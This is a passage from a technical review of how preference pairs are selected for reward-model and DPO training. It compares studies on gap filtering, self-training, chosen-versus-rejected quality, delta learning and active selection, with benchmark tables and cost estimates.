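The subset figures are the best results from six subset sizes, so they are partly luck. That may be why a random subset of about half the data appeared to beat the full dataset for Mistral. The gap filter beat the random subsets by six to nine points, which is a fairer comparison than with the full dataset because both figures are the best of six.

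One reason may be that pairs with narrow gaps often have doubtful labels. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample of the pairs, its labels matched the originals less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest gaps and 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest. Yet the reward models trained on filtered pairs were no more accurate on test pairs and only predicted preferences more confidently. Wider reward gaps move a policy further at the same KL penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from stronger optimisation.

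Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the filter. A single label treats a 60% preference as certain, and they conclude that this error is smaller when gaps are wide. But their derivation multiplies two averages as if they were unrelated, although both depend on the gap. If the model's predicted probability is correct, labelling a pair with gap Δ as certain changes its loss by Δ / (1 + e^Δ). This change is zero for a tie and largest at a gap of about 1.3, so their argument does not justify discarding near-ties.

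Discarding too many pairs also does harm. Lin and colleagues generally got the best results when they kept 50% to 60% of the data. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a 2025 study of policy training, performance fell sharply when the filter removed the 90% of pairs with the smallest score differences. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model that evaluates other models' responses, compared data filtered by a reward model with random subsets of the same size. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and little on others.

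*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates pairs with known target labels and keeps those for which a baseline model assigns the correct label less than 80% probability. West-of-N avoids such pairs, but they can be useful here because their labels don't come from the baseline model.

### Later tests of self-training

He et al. tested self-training on existing pairs of responses. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 44,000 labelled pairs, then had it label the rest of a dataset of roughly 700,000 pairs and kept the labels with at least 80% confidence. After three rounds, its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 68.8 to 84.2, compared with 86.2 when trained on all the original labels. A much smaller model, PairRM, improved from 58.0 to 70.1 overall, but its score on difficult chat prompts fell from 53.3 to 43.0. He et al. attribute such losses to conflicting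 biases, since the easy chat prompts favour longer responses and the difficult ones favour simpler responses.

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) started with 15% of the human labels and also came close to the results from the full set. On one dialogue dataset, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% when trained on all the labels. Most of the gain came in the first round, from pairs that the model could easily tell apart. Adding more of these pairs in the second round helped little and made one model worse, but switching to closer pairs in the third brought further gains. They offer a proof that accuracy never falls if confident labels are right more than half the time, but their second-round results show that this condition isn't enough in practice.

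*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used self-training to learn individual users' preferences. It labels single responses as good or bad, so it has to compare scores across prompts, and ordinary reward training doesn't make those scores comparable. Without a correction, adding these pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users in the training data. When Xu and colleagues added a penalty that kept each pair's average score near zero, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. West-of-N avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

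Xu and colleagues also varied which models wrote the unlabelled responses. Self-training added 3.2 points when the same models had written the labelled responses, but only 0.7 when none of them had. The gain therefore depends on the source of the responses as well as the accuracy of the labels.

A model's consistent mistakes are harder to remove than random ones. *ABC-Align* (2026) argues that adding more pseudo-labels doesn't average out consistent mistakes, so developers need an outside source of correct labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines a model's current labels with those from earlier rounds, which can reduce random variation but can't correct a mistake repeated in every round. In an extreme case, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small policy on its own most common answers to competition mathematics problems. Almost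 all of those answers were wrong. The policy came to give the same answer nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero.

A second model can catch some of these mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which existing preference labels to keep and which to reverse, then checked the decisions against human judgements. With one 8-billion-parameter model, people agreed with 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the reversed ones. With two models combined, they agreed with 86% and 92%.

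## Which chosen and rejected responses make the most useful pairs?

A batch of five scored responses contains ten possible pairs, and a developer must choose which to train on. One view is that the quality of the chosen response matters most, because the policy moves towards it. Another is that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters most, because the policy learns from their difference. Experiments since 2025 support each view under different conditions.

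### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. They gathered five responses from several sources for each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort them into five tiers, from best to worst. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with DPO on pairs from different combinations of tiers. The model's length-controlled win rate before DPO was 12.7. The last column of the table averages four other benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness.

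| Chosen (average score) | Rejected (average score) | Length-controlled win rate | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 25.8 | 68.3 |

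Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than the quality of the rejected one. When the rejected response was always the worst available, choosing better responses raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved the win rate only between 33.6 and 36.5.

Improving the chosen response by 4.0 points also widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by 4.0 points, so part of that 10.7-point gain comes from the wider gap. Moving the rejected response from high to worst widened the gap by 5.3 points without changing the chosen response, and produced a gain of 2.9 points. At that rate, the wider gap explains about a fifth of the 10.7 points, and the better chosen response explains the rest.

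On the other benchmarks, however, the chosen and rejected responses mattered about equally. Improving the chosen response gained 2.9 points, and worsening the rejected one gained 2.1. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the rejected response made little difference on either measure.

Pan and colleagues then built pairs with identical chosen responses and different gaps. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Pairs with better chosen responses also outperformed pairs with a wider gap. Those with an average chosen score of −3.0 and a gap of 1.9 gave a win rate of 31.6, compared with 29.2 for those with an average chosen score of −3.6 and a gap of 4.5.

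The source of the rejected response mattered more than its quality. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own responses as the rejected ones in 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4. The same change added at most two points when the chosen responses were worse.

### Why DPO can behave like SFT

Pan and colleagues also explain when the rejected response should stop mattering. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make the response y more likely. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in proportion to

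w × (g(chosen) − g(rejected)), where w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so w is 1/2 for every pair.

Now suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. Averaged over a policy's own responses, g(y) is zero, because a policy can't make everything it writes more likely at once. If w stays near 1/2, the rejected responses cancel out and leave half of g(chosen), which is the SFT direction. Because w varies slightly with the implicit rewards, a small KL term also remains. The result is approximately the gradient of

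(β/2) × (SFT loss + (β/2) × KL divergence from π_ref)

With β at 0.1, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05, so this form of DPO is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses. The two also scored similarly in the experiment. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses reached a win rate of 37.6, and SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0 and 18.7.

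The approximation weakens as training separates the responses. Once the gap in implicit reward reaches 2, the weight w has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so DPO learns little more from that pair, while SFT would keep learning from it. The cancellation also requires rejected responses to be typical samples. The worst of N samples is not typical, so best-vs-worst pairs push the policy away from whatever low-scoring responses have in common.

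SFT did so well here because the chosen responses were far better than what the model usually wrote. In the RSO experiments, where the responses came from the model itself, training on the best ones alone did much worse than training on pairs.

### When the worst response is too bad

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that none of the four models they trained on best-vs-worst pairs improved steadily as batches grew. Both views predict that larger batches should help, since they improve the chosen response and widen the gap. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and trained each model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 43.1% with 200.

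They next picked seven responses from each batch of 200: the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained every model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Choosing a response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one two standard deviations below it usually worked best, with a win rate of 48.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pairs with scores too close together did badly. With the same chosen response, rejecting one that was one standard deviation above the mean gave a win rate of 34.6.

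The table shows length-controlled win rates for the same model with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected response | Highest-scoring response chosen | Response at +2 standard deviations chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| −2 standard deviations | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| −1 standard deviation | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| +1 standard deviation | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| +2 standard deviations | 28.4 | – |

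In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, when the highest-scoring response was chosen, rejecting a response anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean worked about equally well. They emphasize the low end of that range, but the differences within it are smaller than the sampling error on the benchmark's 805 prompts. Results were clearly worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one or was too close to the chosen one.

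Their remedy is to choose the best of all n responses but reject the worst of only five. With this rule, all four models improved as n increased, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200 samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but that is within the range that worked well.

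The benefit of many samples looks smaller against a stronger baseline. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, rejecting the response at −2 standard deviations gave 49.1 with 400 samples, while pairing the best and worst of five samples gave 45.2. But the SimPO paper reported 48.2 for DPO with five samples on the same model.

### Easy pairs or scoring errors?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Best-vs-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked, and the loss kept falling as n grew even though the win rate didn't rise. This fits the idea that the pairs are too easy, so the policy quickly learns to tell the two responses apart and then has little left to learn.

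Their mathematical argument is weaker. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show that the loss flattens as the gap between the best and worst scores grows. But the DPO loss uses the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so a wide score gap can flatten the loss only if it also makes the responses easier for the policy to separate.

Gap size alone doesn't explain the results either. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 20 responses are about 3.7 standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of 200 about 5.5. Pairing the best of 200 with the response at −2 standard deviations gives a gap of about 4.7. That pairing scored 48.1, higher than the best and worst of 20, which have a narrower gap. Using the response at −2 standard deviations, roughly the fifth-lowest of 200, instead of the lowest recovered about five points.

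This suggests that the lowest-scoring responses are unusual. They may be broken text, such as endless repetition or an answer in the wrong language, which the policy rarely writes and gains little from avoiding. They may also be decent responses that the reward model badly underrates. Either kind is more likely to appear in a larger batch. Xiao and colleagues don't report what these responses looked like, so readers can't tell from the published results which kind they were.

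Errors at the top of the ranking are a less likely cause. If the reward model often gave its highest score to a bad response, choosing the highest-scoring response would hurt results no matter which response was rejected. But when the rejected response was the one at −2 standard deviations, choosing the highest-scoring response did as well as choosing the one at +2 when there were 200 samples, and only 1.6 points worse when there were 400.

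### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, can improve a model beyond the level of either one.

The simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model learned to add headings, and it added far more than any training response contained. DPO could similarly overshoot on other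 qualities that are good only in moderation.

The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the chosen responses in the remaining pairs lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on those pairs raised it to 64.5.

They then replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that uses responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o to judge them. In their version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge checked the labels. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks after training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used.

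| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

Even chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model 11 points weaker than the student gave a gain of 2.1. They worked just as well as the chosen responses in the original data, although GPT-4o rated them lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44.

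To see how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be, Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as those of the model being trained.

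The student became worse when trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, even though the gap was positive. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

### Why two poor teachers can help

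Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, in which a model separates two classes using a weighted sum of the inputs. A model's strength is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the correct ones. Call it α₀ for the student, α_c for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and α_r for the weaker one. Training moves the student towards one teacher and away from the other, which helps if

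(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. Suppose the student classifies 86% of cases correctly and the teachers 67% and 60%, which correspond to cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Training then helps if the overlap is below about 0.04. If the student were no better than the stronger teacher, training could help with an overlap of up to 0.3. With a large number of inputs, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero, but language models trained on similar text may share more of their errors than this assumes. The proof also requires training to stop before the student learns the teachers' mistakes.

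*Olmo 3*, the 2025 report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the method at a larger scale. Its developers paired responses from Qwen3-32B with those from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. SFT on the Qwen3-32B responses made the reasoning model worse, while DPO on the pairs brought large gains in mathematics and code. The developers suggest that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already trained on. Running DPO before reinforcement learning also gave better final results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model contained 125,000 of these Qwen3 pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn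 conversations.

### How chosen responses become less likely

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that DPO can widen the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses by making both less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins fewer. A good response that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore loses probability if the policy already predicts 80%.

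Most chosen responses in a DPO dataset appear in only one pair, which they win. Their observed win rate is therefore 100%, and the model's predicted win rate is always lower, so the condition implies that they should always become more likely. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response did become more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it wasn't in the data. But when they took a step on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely.

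The theorem fails to predict this because it treats each response as if the model could adjust its probability separately. In a network, all responses share the same parameters, so a step that changes one changes others. For a small step on one pair, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

g(chosen) · g(chosen) − g(chosen) · g(rejected)

where the dot multiplies two directions and is large when they agree. Imagine a model with one parameter, where g is 1 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one. The chosen response then changes by 1 − 2 = −1, and the rejected one by 2 − 4 = −2. Both become less likely, yet the gap between them grows by 1, which is all that the loss requires. With thousands of pairs, each chosen response also feels the steps meant for other pairs, including those that lower the probability of similar rejected responses.

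The same limitation applies to a theorem by Pan and colleagues, under which DPO never changes the probability of a response that appears in no pair. If that held for real networks, training on 41,633 prompts would have no effect on any other prompt, and Geng and colleagues could not have observed 81 headings per response. The log-ratio formula for DPO's target also treats responses separately, so it describes which way the data push the model but not how a network generalises.

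A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always harmful. If both responses are worse than what the policy can write, the policy should shift probability from both to better responses. A fall may be more likely when the two responses are nearly identical, because their gradients then point in similar directions. This could help explain why CLAIR's lightly revised pairs did poorly under DPO in their original test.

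### A test of improved chosen responses

Kim and colleagues also tested whether improving the chosen responses helps in practice. They trained one copy of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For a second copy, they replaced each chosen response with the one a reward model scored highest among several samples from the starting model. The second copy won 52.7% of comparisons with the first. They then drew new chosen responses from the second copy and trained it again. The resulting model won 52.1% of comparisons with the second copy and 58.6% with the first.

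Replacing the chosen responses once therefore brought only a small gain. The 58.6% figure is harder to interpret, because that model had also gone through a second round of DPO. Rewards rose with each round, but the reward model that measured them had also selected the training responses.

A simplified model in the same paper suggests that selection helps most early in training. Its policy answers each prompt with a number drawn from a normal distribution, and the reward rises as that number gets closer to a target. When the policy is far from the target, pairing the best of K draws with an ordinary draw gives the loss a steeper curve than pairing two ordinary draws, which makes the target easier to locate. Near the target, selection makes the curve shallower than ordinary pairs do, because the best draws all lie near the middle of the distribution.

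### Measuring the quality of a pair

Two responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal propose a measure called DCRM, for distance-calibrated reward margin, which divides the difference a developer wants by the total difference between the responses:

DCRM = (σ(score difference) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

Edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference measures how much more likely the starting model was to write one response than the other. A high value means that the responses score differently but are otherwise similar.

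Across the models Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score difference alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. They then used DCRM to choose pairs, comparing every possible pair in a batch instead of taking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own responses, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356 and the score difference by about 15%, and the trained models improved. One drawback is that DCRM favours pairs of short responses, because edit distance grows with length.

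Their experiments also show how delta learning can fail. They always chose the response from Gemma-2-9B and rejected the one from Mistral-7B, because Gemma is the stronger model. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's win rate from 14.2 to 10.3. When a reward model labeled the same responses instead, DPO raised the win rate to 20.0. The reward model ranked Mistral's response higher about 30% of the time. The trained model also picked up differences in style, such as Gemma's greater use of emojis. Geng and colleagues paired models from the same family, which probably differ less in style, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's 80.5% of the time.

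Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for choosing pairs with a small gap in implicit reward between the two responses. They used a model already trained with DPO to compute this gap for each pair in four datasets, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs gave length-controlled win rates about one point higher than training on random subsets of the same size. It also matched or beat training on the full datasets, with gains of up to 2.4 points.

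They reason that the weight w in the DPO step is largest when the gap is small. But they measure the gap with the model that selects the pairs. The model they train starts with a gap of zero on every pair, so all pairs initially have the same weight. Ranking from the smallest gap also puts negative gaps first. In those pairs the selecting model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and some of the labels may be wrong.

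These findings conflict less directly with the evidence for wide gaps than they seem to, because an implicit reward gap measures how far DPO has already separated two responses, not how much they differ in quality. A pair can differ greatly in quality but have a small implicit gap if the selecting model hasn't learned what makes one response better.

### How far the results agree

Much of the dispute stems from how good the chosen responses are relative to the model being trained. Pan and colleagues used chosen responses good enough that training the model only to imitate them nearly tripled the win rate, so contrasting them with rejected responses added little. In Geng and colleagues' work, the chosen responses were no better than the model's own, so imitating them did harm and only the contrast could help.

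Both teams trained the same starting model, but they used different benchmarks, and that choice also matters. Pan and colleagues found their largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, which judges open-ended answers. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. On benchmarks like these, Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results depend almost as much on the rejected response as on the chosen one.

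The studies mostly agree that models learn little from pairs whose responses are too close in quality, and that widening the gap beyond a certain point adds little. The decline that Xiao and colleagues found appeared only with dozens of samples per prompt, while Pan and colleagues used the worst of five responses. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's responses in Olmo 3 were also poor, but they were that model's normal output rather than a better model's rare failures.

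It remains unclear why preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over a 32-billion-parameter model's did harm. Pan and colleagues also paired two strong responses, the best one and another high-scoring one, yet their pairs raised the win rate from 12.7 to 33.6. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of the gap between chosen and rejected responses matter besides its size. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) treats pair selection as an unsolved problem, because a policy can improve on DPO's objective while its answers get worse.

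Developers can apply both criteria at once. For helpfulness data, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates only if the best scores above 6 out of 10 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. It also describes dropping pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. With large batches, these rules would still allow the extreme rejected responses that hurt Xiao and colleagues' models.

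## Does guided selection beat ordinary pairs at the same cost?

For 10,000 prompts, ordinary pairs require 20,000 responses and 10,000 comparisons. Best-vs-worst pairs from batches of 16 require 160,000 responses and as many scores, but yield only 10,000 pairs. The same number of responses would be enough for 80,000 ordinary pairs.

| | Ordinary pairs | Best-vs-worst, N = 16 | Ordinary pairs, same generation budget |
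|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 20,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Scores, if a model does the ranking | 20,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Comparisons, if people do the ranking | 10,000 | 220,000 | 80,000 |
| Pairs to train on | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The figure of 220,000 comparisons is based on a knockout tournament, which takes 22 comparisons to find the best and worst of 16 responses. If people do the ranking, guided selection is by far the most expensive option. If a reward model does it, scoring takes little compute, and guided selection has the advantage of a smaller training set.

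Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. DPO also runs the reference model, which brings the training total to eight. By this rough count, if the reward model is as large as the policy, the compute needed to produce 10,000 best-vs-worst pairs and train on them once would be enough to do the same with about 33,000 ordinary pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

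Each extra response widens the score gap more in small batches than in large ones. If scores are normally distributed, the two responses in an ordinary pair are about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average. The best and worst of four are about 2.1 apart, and the best and worst of 16 are about 3.5 apart. The first two extra responses therefore widen the gap by about 0.9, and the next 12 add only about 1.5.

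Few published experiments hold the total cost fixed. Most give each method the same number of prompts or pairs without counting the extra responses that selection uses. *Finding the Sweet Spot*, for example, compared datasets built from 5 and from 200 responses per prompt. The reward-model experiments by Pukdee and colleagues come closer to an equal-cost test, but their batches of 16 used twice as many responses as ordinary pairs to reach the same accuracy. With the same number of responses, the larger batches would have had to reach that accuracy with half as many pairs.

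### Labelling two responses out of 30

When labels cost more than text, a developer can generate many responses and label only the two that look most useful. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. A reward predictor estimates a range for each response's reward.
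3. A selection rule uses these ranges to pick two responses.
4. A judge model scores the two, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response.
5. After every 64 prompts, the predictor trains on the labels collected so far.

The predictor consists of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model. The average of their outputs gives the estimate, and the spread of their outputs gives the width of the range.

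Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for selecting pairs with wide gaps. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. DRTS draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. Of three older rules, InfoMax picks the comparison with the least certain outcome, while DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response and so tend to compare two strong ones.

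Suppose the reward of response A lies between 1.5 and 2.5, that of B between 0.5 and 3.0, and that of C between −1.0 and 0. DeltaUCB picks B and C because their rewards could differ by as much as 4.0, compared with 3.5 for A and C. InfoMax picks A and B because either could easily be better.

The judge was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which rated responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Letting it reason before scoring made it about 15 times slower and lowered its agreement with existing labels from 76.7% to 73.5%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model outscored this judge on a reward-model benchmark, but in early experiments, policies trained on its labels were significantly worse. The scorer that needs the least compute may therefore not be good enough.

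The table shows how many points each rule added when Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on about 60,000 pairs. The first DPO column gives the gain in the average of four benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2). The model averaged 50.6 on these four before this training. The second DPO column leaves out AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2 for a reward model trained on the same pairs, from a starting score of 29.0.

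| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO, all four | DPO, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback style: best of four and a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| Best-vs-worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Model size: Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
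| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |

Under DPO, the rules that produced wide gaps between chosen and rejected scores did far better than the rest. The lower-scoring rejected responses seem to be the reason. Chosen responses averaged 4.75 out of 5 under both the UltraFeedback-style rule and DRTS, but rejected ones averaged 3.81 and 1.97 respectively. Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response mattered more, but here the responses came from a pool of 30 models, and the chosen ones scored close to the top of the scale under most rules, so there was little room to improve them.

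Training on best-vs-worst pairs added 21 more points on AlpacaEval 2 than training on random pairs, but led to a score 4.4 points lower on instruction following.

The pairs that did best under DPO also took the fewest resources to make. They match a large model's response with a small model's, as in delta learning, which requires only two responses per prompt and no labels. But the same pairs produced a poor reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. Another possible explanation is that the reward model could learn to detect the larger model's style instead of the quality of the response.

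### What the one-sixth claim covers

Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. With DPO, training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 pairs selected by random, UltraFeedback-style or older active rules. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection.

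The claim is based on the number of labels, not the number of responses. Guided selection takes 300,000 responses to produce 10,000 pairs, while 60,000 random pairs take 120,000. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that for the full set of prompts, generating the responses took 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. If the judge had scored only the selected responses, 5,000 to 10,000 guided pairs would have taken roughly 56 to 112 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 60,000 random pairs. On that estimate, guided selection beat random pairs with similar compute, and training on the smaller dataset also took less compute.

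That result depends on the training loss. Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with SimPO, which replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token. Training on random pairs then raised scores by 16.6 points, compared with 18.1 for both UltraFeedback-style and DRTS pairs and 14.8 for best-vs-worst pairs. SimPO scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs with different random seeds, so most of these differences could be due to chance. However, random pairs needed a large dataset to do this well, while DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best results with far fewer pairs.

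Repeated runs also weaken the results for reward models. Over five seeds, reward-model gains averaged 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the selection rules separately for DPO and reward models, so the repeated runs may have used settings that suited reward models less well. The DPO gains averaged 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

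On three other sets of prompts, full best-vs-worst selection did slightly better under DPO than either active rule. It gained 10.8 to 13.8 points, compared with 8.8 to 11.4 for the active rules and 3.3 to 5.2 for random pairs. Judging two well-chosen responses therefore achieved most of the gain from judging all 30.

Using fewer models could lower the cost of generation. With DRTS, the five largest and five smallest models together gave a gain of 9.0 points, compared with 11.2 for all 30. Using only the 15 largest reduced the gain to 1.7, presumably because their responses were too similar in quality. The 15 smallest gave a gain of 7.3 and are much cheaper to run.

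### Stopping when another draw isn't worth it

Active selection saves labels but still generates every response. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, save on generation by drawing responses one at a time and stopping when another is unlikely to help. If z is the best score so far and r is the next score, the basic rule is to stop when

average of max(r − z, 0) ≤ c

where c is the cost of a draw in units of reward. The left side counts only improvements, because a worse response leaves the best one unchanged.

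Suppose scores follow a known normal distribution and c is 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the rule stops at the first response at least about 0.9 above the mean, which takes between five and six draws on average. If the standard deviation is 2, the threshold rises to about 2.5 above the mean, which takes nearly ten draws on average. If it is 0.25, the rule accepts any response above the mean, and two draws are usually enough. The rule draws more responses for prompts where scores vary more.

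The mean and spread aren't known in advance, so BEACON starts with three draws and updates its estimates after each new one. It also takes into account how many draws remain before a fixed maximum. Drawing one response at a time is slow. Batches of four made sampling 2.3 times faster and raised the average number of draws only from 15.8 to 17.2.

With a maximum of 32 draws, BEACON did slightly worse than best-of-32 but used far fewer responses. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-7B won 33.5% of comparisons with an average of 7.8 draws and 36.0% with best-of-32. Grok-3-mini won 92.8% with an average of 4.0 draws and 94.0% with best-of-32. Wan and colleagues also adjusted c until BEACON's average number of draws matched a fixed N, and BEACON then achieved higher accuracy and rewards than best-of-N. This test shows that adaptive batches are better than fixed ones for choosing answers, but it doesn't compare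 guided selection with ordinary pairs.

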